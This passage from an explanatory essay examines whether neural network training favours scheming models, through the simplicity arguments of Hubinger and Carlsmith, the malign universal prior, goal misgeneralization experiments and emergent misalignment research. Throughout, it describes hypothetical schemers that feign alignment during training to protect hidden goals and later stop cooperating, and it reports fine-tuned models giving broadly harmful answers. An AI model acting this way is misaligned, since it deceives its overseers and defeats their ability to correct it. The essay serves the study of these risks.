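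The comparison also counts only one program for the non-schemers. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that many objectives might be closely correlated with reward without leading to deception. These would not be exactly what the developers wanted but could still be safe in practice, for example if they concerned only the near future. Hubinger agreed that including them would complicate the argument. If there were a thousand such objectives of 45 bits each, the limit on the odds in the first example would fall from 32,768 to one to about 33 to one.

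### The two unmeasured lengths

Nobody has measured m or n for any trained network. Hubinger says that we are "some number of bits underwater", meaning that training favours deceptive models by an unknown amount. He thinks a modest change to training might reverse a 10-bit difference, but that developers might have to redesign training fundamentally to reverse one of 10,000 bits. His view that training favours deceptive models at all is also a guess. Changing the universal machine could also reverse a 15-bit difference in Kolmogorov complexity.

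People disagree about m partly because they disagree about what a schemer needs that other models lack. A member of Hubinger's audience suggested that a schemer must be more complex because it needs a goal of its own as well as a model of the training process. Hubinger answered that it needs more computation but not a longer description. Every capable model has to understand the world, including its own training, and be able to plan. A schemer can use these abilities to work out what its developers want each time it acts, so its weights don't have to store that information separately. On this account, m covers little more than caring about the long term.

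The formula also assumes that a model has a separate place for its goal, and that the goal can be changed without affecting anything else. Belrose and Pope doubt that training would produce such a "goal slot". A model that can pursue any goal has to retain information that is irrelevant to its present one, and engineers generally get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling it from reusable parts. One commenter replied that evolution also shaped organisms as wholes, yet they turned out to be very modular. If a network has no goal slot, the value of m may differ between schemers with different goals.

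Belrose and Pope also argue that an explicit objective inside a system might not be its goal in any important sense. They imagine hospital software that asks a language model for many surgical plans and chooses the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, the software might tell staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. They don't expect it to start blackmailing administrators, because the plans a classifier scores most extremely are not usually the ones that best achieve what it is supposed to measure. This is plausible for a system of that design, but it is less clear that it applies to a model trained to carry out long tasks in the world, which is the case Carlsmith considers.

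### Whether a preference for speed would help

In his talk, Hubinger does see some hope in the possibility that networks are not biased purely towards simplicity. A schemer has to reason from its own goal to the conclusion that it should play along before it can work on the task, whereas an aligned model can start on the task directly. If training also favours models that need less computation, it might favour the aligned model, even if the schemer has a shorter description.

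But Hubinger doesn't have much hope for this, because he expects developers to move away from such a bias. His evidence is an experiment in which researchers trained language models of different sizes to translate. The models that were just large enough to fit the training data did worst on new data, and larger ones did better. He concludes that real data favour simple algorithms over fast ones. However, a smaller network has fewer weights to describe as well as fewer operations to perform, so the same result could also count against one kind of simplicity.

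If the bias did include running time, the calculation would need another term for each model. Under the simple speed prior described earlier, a schemer that took twice as long to run would lose only one bit. The penalty could be much larger in a network with a fixed number of layers. A model that writes out its reasoning could avoid most of that larger penalty, though developers can train such a model to keep its reasoning short.

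### The argument that the universal prior is malign

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a different argument connecting Solomonoff induction with deception in 2016, and Mark Xu later developed it. Some short programs simulate universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in some of them. If these beings worked out that someone was using the universal prior to make important decisions, they could make their universe output accurate predictions at first and misleading ones when it mattered. These programs might have enough weight to influence the predictor. The argument requires unlimited computation, since the predictor has to run the simulated universes, and *Scheming AIs* calls its relevance to contemporary neural networks extremely unclear in a footnote. Belrose and Pope suggest that it inspired the literature on scheming, but others reply that worries about scheming are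 older and do not involve simulated life. In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, one of Hubinger's critics was willing to accept that the universal prior is malign, and took this as a reason not to model deep learning with it. Hubinger said that Solomonoff induction was not his real reason for expecting deceptive alignment, and that he had brought it up only to show what was wrong with the argument about memorisation.

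## Whether one goal is simpler than another by enough to matter

Nobody has measured the program lengths on which Hubinger's odds depend, but we can estimate how much they could differ. Carlsmith attempts this in his report on scheming and concludes that schemers can probably have simpler goals than other models, but that the difference may be very small in a network that already has a model of the world.

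### Carlsmith's estimates

Apart from trivial simplicity, Carlsmith considers two measures. One, which is Hubinger's, is the length of the code needed to write the network's algorithm in a language such as Python, and it is close to Kolmogorov complexity. The other is the number of weights the network uses to encode the algorithm. Carlsmith mostly uses the second, because it doesn't depend on a choice of programming language and because a network has a limited number of weights. The second measure also provides a reason why training might favour simplicity, since an algorithm that uses fewer weights leaves more free for other work that earns reward.

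He then compares the simplest goal of each kind that would earn full reward. As in Hubinger's comparison, a schemer can have a very simple goal, so how much simpler it is than the alternative depends on what the developers reward. "Act in accordance with human values" may be a complicated goal, but "get gold coins" is not. Hubinger and his co-authors have suggested that predicting the next word accurately is about as simple a goal as the simplest long-term ones.

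For the complicated case, Carlsmith estimates an upper limit on how many weights a simpler goal could save. He assumes that a model with a trillion weights uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and that it has at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then uses at most a million weights on average, so a schemer whose goal took a single weight would save about a millionth of the network's weights.

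Even this is too generous, because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty if training rewards honesty. The relevant quantity is the added complexity of turning a concept the model already has into a goal. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese aesthetic ideal of imperfection and impermanence. Wabi-sabi may be harder to learn, but it isn't obvious that a model with both concepts needs more weights to pursue one than the other.

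Hubinger sometimes describes a goal as a pointer to a concept. Carlsmith imagines a numbered list of concepts in which simpler ones come first. If pleasure is number 15 and wabi-sabi is number 125,355, their addresses take 4 and 17 bits. A schemer could have whichever suitable goal has the shortest address, while an honest model would need the address of the goal its developers specified. Carlsmith thinks this is probably the best simplicity argument for scheming that considers only the finished models, but he doubts that we should rely on the picture of a list.

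The concepts in a list of 2^50 can be given addresses that average at most 50 bits. If storing each bit takes one weight and the honest model's goal has an address of average length, a schemer saves at most 50 of the model's trillion weights.

### Fifty weights and fifty bits

Fifty weights are a negligible share of the network. But if the bridge premise holds, and training favours short programs exponentially, a 50-bit advantage would make the schemer 2^50 (about a million billion) times as likely. Carlsmith's estimate therefore doesn't show that the advantage is small unless the bridge premise is false.

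He doesn't assume that it does. If simplicity matters only because it frees weights for other uses, then 50 spare weights in a trillion would hardly affect the reward. Deciding between these accounts would require measuring how much more often training produces a goal for each bit the goal saves. Louis's group has used sampling experiments to estimate such a rate for functions of seven inputs, but nobody has done so for the goals of a language model.

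Carlsmith thinks a schemer could also need weights that other models don't, because it has to reason about why reward is useful to it and when to stop cooperating. If this reasoning took 60 bits, it would outweigh a saving of 50 bits on the goal. If Hubinger is right that a schemer can do this reasoning with abilities every capable model has, it would need far fewer additional bits, but this hasn't been measured either.

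If training selects the simplest possible goal whatever path it takes, a schemer trained to collect gold coins might have the goal of maximising hydrogen in the universe, because hydrogen is easy to specify. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions. Training might make the concepts it uses easier to specify, in which case a schemer would more probably have a goal related to gold. But the specified goal and the reward would also become easier to specify, because training uses them most.

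He sees a further conflict with the idea that a model schemes to protect its goal from training. If training keeps simplifying the goal of a model that performs well, performing well doesn't protect the goal, and the model has less reason to scheme.

### Translating between languages

Most claims that one goal is simpler than another rely on how long the goals are in English or in some imagined code. To see when such an order carries over to another language, let K₁ and K₂ be the complexities in the two languages. By the invariance theorem, translating a program from the first language into the second adds at most c₁ bits, and translating in the other direction adds at most c₂. For any goals A and B,

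K₂(A) ≤ K₁(A) + c₁ and K₂(B) ≥ K₁(B) − c₂.

Subtracting the first from the second gives

K₂(B) − K₂(A) ≥ K₁(B) − K₁(A) − (c₁ + c₂).

If A is simpler in the first language, it is therefore guaranteed to be simpler in the second only when the difference exceeds c₁ + c₂. Suppose A takes 50 bits in the first language, B takes 70, and c₁ and c₂ are each 200 bits. The difference is 20 bits and c₁ + c₂ is 400, so the theory doesn't determine which goal is simpler in the second language. A could take as many as 250 bits there, and B only a few. A would be guaranteed to be simpler only if B took more than 450 bits in the first language.

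But the order doesn't have to change. If the shortest way to express either goal in the second language is to run an interpreter for the first language, both goals become 200 bits longer and A remains simpler by 20. B can overtake A only if the second language has a shortcut that shortens B more than A, such as a built-in command for B. Whether a network has such a shortcut depends on what it has learned and how it is built.

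Two languages are sure to agree on which goal is simpler only if translating between them takes few bits compared with the difference between the goals. The languages natural to a network might be so similar that translation takes very few bits. Carlsmith has the impression that different measures of complexity often agree, though he adds that this could have many explanations. But even if translation took only 5 bits each way, the order would be guaranteed only for differences above 10 bits, which already means odds of a thousand to one under the bridge premise. English is also a poor guide to a network's language, as some of the experiments below show.

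Another reply is that a pretrained network already has concepts such as "what the user wants". Defining this concept from scratch would take a very long program, but a model trained on millions of conversations may only need to point to it, and relativised Solomonoff induction would count only the length of the pointer.

We can roughly estimate the effect by giving more frequent concepts shorter codes. A concept that makes up one in a thousand references in the training text would get a code of about 10 bits, and one that makes up one in a million would get about 20 bits. On this measure, a goal that the text mentions often is simple even if it is very hard to define.

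This reply weakens the argument that human values are too complicated for training to find. But a model trained on human writing also learns about revenge, greed and the ambitions of fictional villains, so these would also take little extra information to specify. Which goal takes the least then depends on the particular model and can't be determined from a description of the goals alone.

### Coins, corners and colours

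Researchers have often called a goal simple after watching a network learn it. In CoinRun, the video game described earlier, an agent learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues reported this experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They expect unintended goals to be easier to learn than the intended one, perhaps because those goals use simpler features or provide rewards more often. But they did not measure how simple either goal was, and they say only that going right "appears to be easier for the agent to learn".

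The agent had two parts, an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated how much reward would follow. In one test, the agent could pass through the wall at the end of the level. The actor kept going right and passed through it in all 114 cases, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The same training had thus produced two different unintended goals, and the claim that going right was the simplest goal available explains only the actor's.

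Such an agent's score can also be a poor guide to what it has learned. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always on the right still reached the coin in 59.13% of test levels where it was elsewhere, but a baseline agent reached it in 55.50%. Most of the apparent success may therefore have been accidental.

Varying the coin's position changes the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when coins appeared anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training, the agent learned to collect them anywhere in the level. An agent that went to that fifth before looking for a coin would have done as well in training. We can call the intended goal simpler than that agent's goal, but again we already know the result.

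Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. A natural explanation is that colour is simpler than shape, since the agent receives colours directly but has to work out shapes.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined this explanation by training over 1,000 agents in a smaller maze. The agents received each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent could find the yellow line through either grid. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a green line, many agents went for the line, as if they had learned its shape, while others chose the gem. On a black background, the agents split about evenly between a red line and a green one.

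Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that each agent had settled on a colour channel, and that the choice was arbitrary. The agents differed only in their random seed, which set their starting weights and training levels. An agent's preference between the red and green lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference between the gem and the red line, so the choice of channel did not explain everything. Still, the result shows the problem with ranking goals by how simple they sound in English. These agents could learn what we call "yellow" in several ways, each with different consequences when the colours changed.

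Image classifiers have shown more consistent preferences. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on images where colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the correct label perfectly, and tested them on images where these cues conflicted. Three types of network, each trained from ten starting points, all relied mainly on colour. Networks that used the preferred cues also took up far more of weight space than networks that used the others.

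Scimeca and colleagues explain the ranking with estimates of each cue's Kolmogorov complexity, which *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes as roughly the complexity of the simplest function that can memorise the labels. These estimates are at least separate from the networks' choice between cues, so they could have failed to match it. However, Scimeca and colleagues had already observed the ranking before they used the estimates to explain it.

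Experiments that change the bias and find that the preferred feature changes with it are better evidence. Teney and colleagues did this with coloured digits, adjusting networks so that their functions before training were more or less complex, as measured by Lempel-Ziv. Networks that started with simple functions learned the colour more easily, while accuracy on the digit peaked at a medium level of complexity. The complexity measurements did not depend on what the networks later learned, and neither did the description lengths that Marty and colleagues used to predict when a network would switch features. But both results are about features of images, and a classifier that uses colour does not pursue colour as a goal.

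### Narrow and general misalignment

The closest thing to a measured comparison of dispositions in language models comes from work on emergent misalignment. A model fine-tuned on harmful examples from one narrow area, such as insecure code, may also start to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. One possible explanation is that "behave badly" is simpler than "behave badly when writing code". But few people seem to have drawn this conclusion in advance. Turner, Soligo and colleagues mention in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that a survey of experts, conducted before the discovery was published, showed that the result was highly unexpected.

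A very small change to a model can produce emergent misalignment. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues study it using rank-1 adapters on only nine layers of a language model. A rank-1 adapter changes a matrix of weights by adding the product of one column and one row of numbers. For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, training adjusts 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. This fits the idea that the model already has a concept of bad behaviour and that fine-tuning only has to select it.

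To find out why models learn the general disposition, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, tried to train a model to give bad advice only about medicine. Ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples produced bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. They then added examples of good advice on other subjects. With five good examples for each bad one, the model still became generally misaligned. With twelve, it did not, but it gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

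Researchers limited the misalignment to medical advice by adding a penalty for any change in the model's answers on other subjects. The penalty used the KL divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

The researchers then compared the two dispositions directly. They trained each in three forms at layer 24 of a 48-layer model: a rank-1 adapter, a larger adapter, and a steering vector, which is a list of numbers added to the model's internal signals. They rescaled each to a range of sizes and measured how well it fitted the bad medical advice. The general disposition achieved a lower loss with a smaller weight norm.

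They also tested stability by replacing the trained numbers x with

√(1−ε²)·x + ε·y,

where y is random noise at right angles to x. At every level of noise ε, the narrow version's loss rose more. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model became generally misaligned.

The norm here measures how much a pretrained model was changed, so it takes account of the concepts the model already has. It is probably the best available estimate of how much it takes to specify one disposition instead of another. However, the general version also fitted the training data better, whereas the third step of the simplicity argument compares outcomes that fit equally well. Training may therefore have favoured the general version because of its lower loss, not its simplicity.

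In the discussion of these results, one of the researchers suggests how the two might be connected. A narrow model needs a filter that recognises medical questions, and the loss function heavily penalises the filter's mistakes. For example, if the filter fails on 1% of examples, and on those the narrow model gives the expected answer a probability 2^100 times lower than the general model does, the failures add one bit to the narrow model's average loss. Its average loss would then be higher than the general model's even if it did half a bit better on every other example. A reader objects that language models are very good at recognising medical questions, so the filter should rarely fail.

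Another reader is not very surprised by the result. The training data came from a short prompt asking for subtle misalignment, and the reader thinks such an instruction should be easier to learn than one with a condition attached. But they admit they would have predicted less generalisation than the experiments found.

If simplicity is instead measured by how little a change alters the model's behaviour, the order reverses and the narrow version is simpler. Even on medical questions, the general version's answers differed from the original model's about twice as much as the narrow version's did, measured by KL divergence.

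Later experiments suggest that the preference is robust but may have more than one cause. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice while varying how the size of the training steps changed over time. No run was clearly better aligned in general at a similar or lower training loss. They also found that the model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning accounted for 20–50% of the variation in how harmless its answers were afterwards. They checked this relationship on questions left out of the fit, but fitting it required results from fine-tuned models, so it is not a forecast made in advance.

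Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The answers with the most negative votes caused broad misalignment, and so did the answers with the most positive votes, to a lesser degree. A simple concept of bad behaviour doesn't easily explain why good answers would have this effect. Zhang and colleagues raise the possibility that fine-tuning makes a model forget some of its earlier safety training.

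### A prediction before the test

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, derived a prediction about simplicity from theory and then tested it. Their measure of complexity is the local learning coefficient λ from singular learning theory, which they extend to an idealised form of reinforcement learning. After n episodes, the ideal learner gives a region of weight space a probability that depends on

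n·G + λ·ln n,

where G is the regret, or how far the expected reward falls below the best possible. The region with the lowest total is the most probable. The first term grows faster than the second, so the learner should begin with simple policies that earn less and later switch to complex ones that earn more. Elliott and colleagues predicted that ordinary training would proceed in similar stages, with λ rising whenever the regret suddenly fell.

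They trained networks to guide a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top left corner in 40% of episodes and could be anywhere in the other 60%. A typical network first moved up or left at random. It then learned to head for the corner, collecting the cheese if it lay on the way, and finally learned to go straight to the cheese. The average λ over 25 networks was 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third, as they had expected from the theory.

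The same formula indicates when a simpler but worse policy should win. If its λ is lower by δλ and its regret is higher by δG, the ideal learner prefers it as long as

δλ > (n / ln n)·δG.

Between the second and third stages, δλ is about 203. If heading for the corner added only 0.01 to regret, the ideal learner would prefer it for about the first 250,000 episodes. In the gold coin example, both goals earn the same reward, so δG is zero. The ideal learner would then favour the goal with the lower λ however long training lasted, by odds of about n^δλ to one. After 10,000 episodes, a difference of 1 in λ would mean odds of 10,000 to one.

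These odds apply to the ideal learner, and Elliott and colleagues say that its exact relation to the results of SGD is still unknown. λ also depends on more than the goal. In the final stage, it gradually fell while the networks' behaviour hardly changed, apparently because their implementation of the same policy became simpler.

If the cheese is always in the corner during training, seeking the corner works as well as seeking the cheese, and agents learn to seek the corner. This is the kind of tie that step three is about. The measured values of λ don't directly apply there, because the training levels affect the geometry. The values also came from networks that had already learned each policy. The theory predicted that complexity would rise during training, but nobody had used λ to predict that the networks would seek the corner before they sought the cheese.
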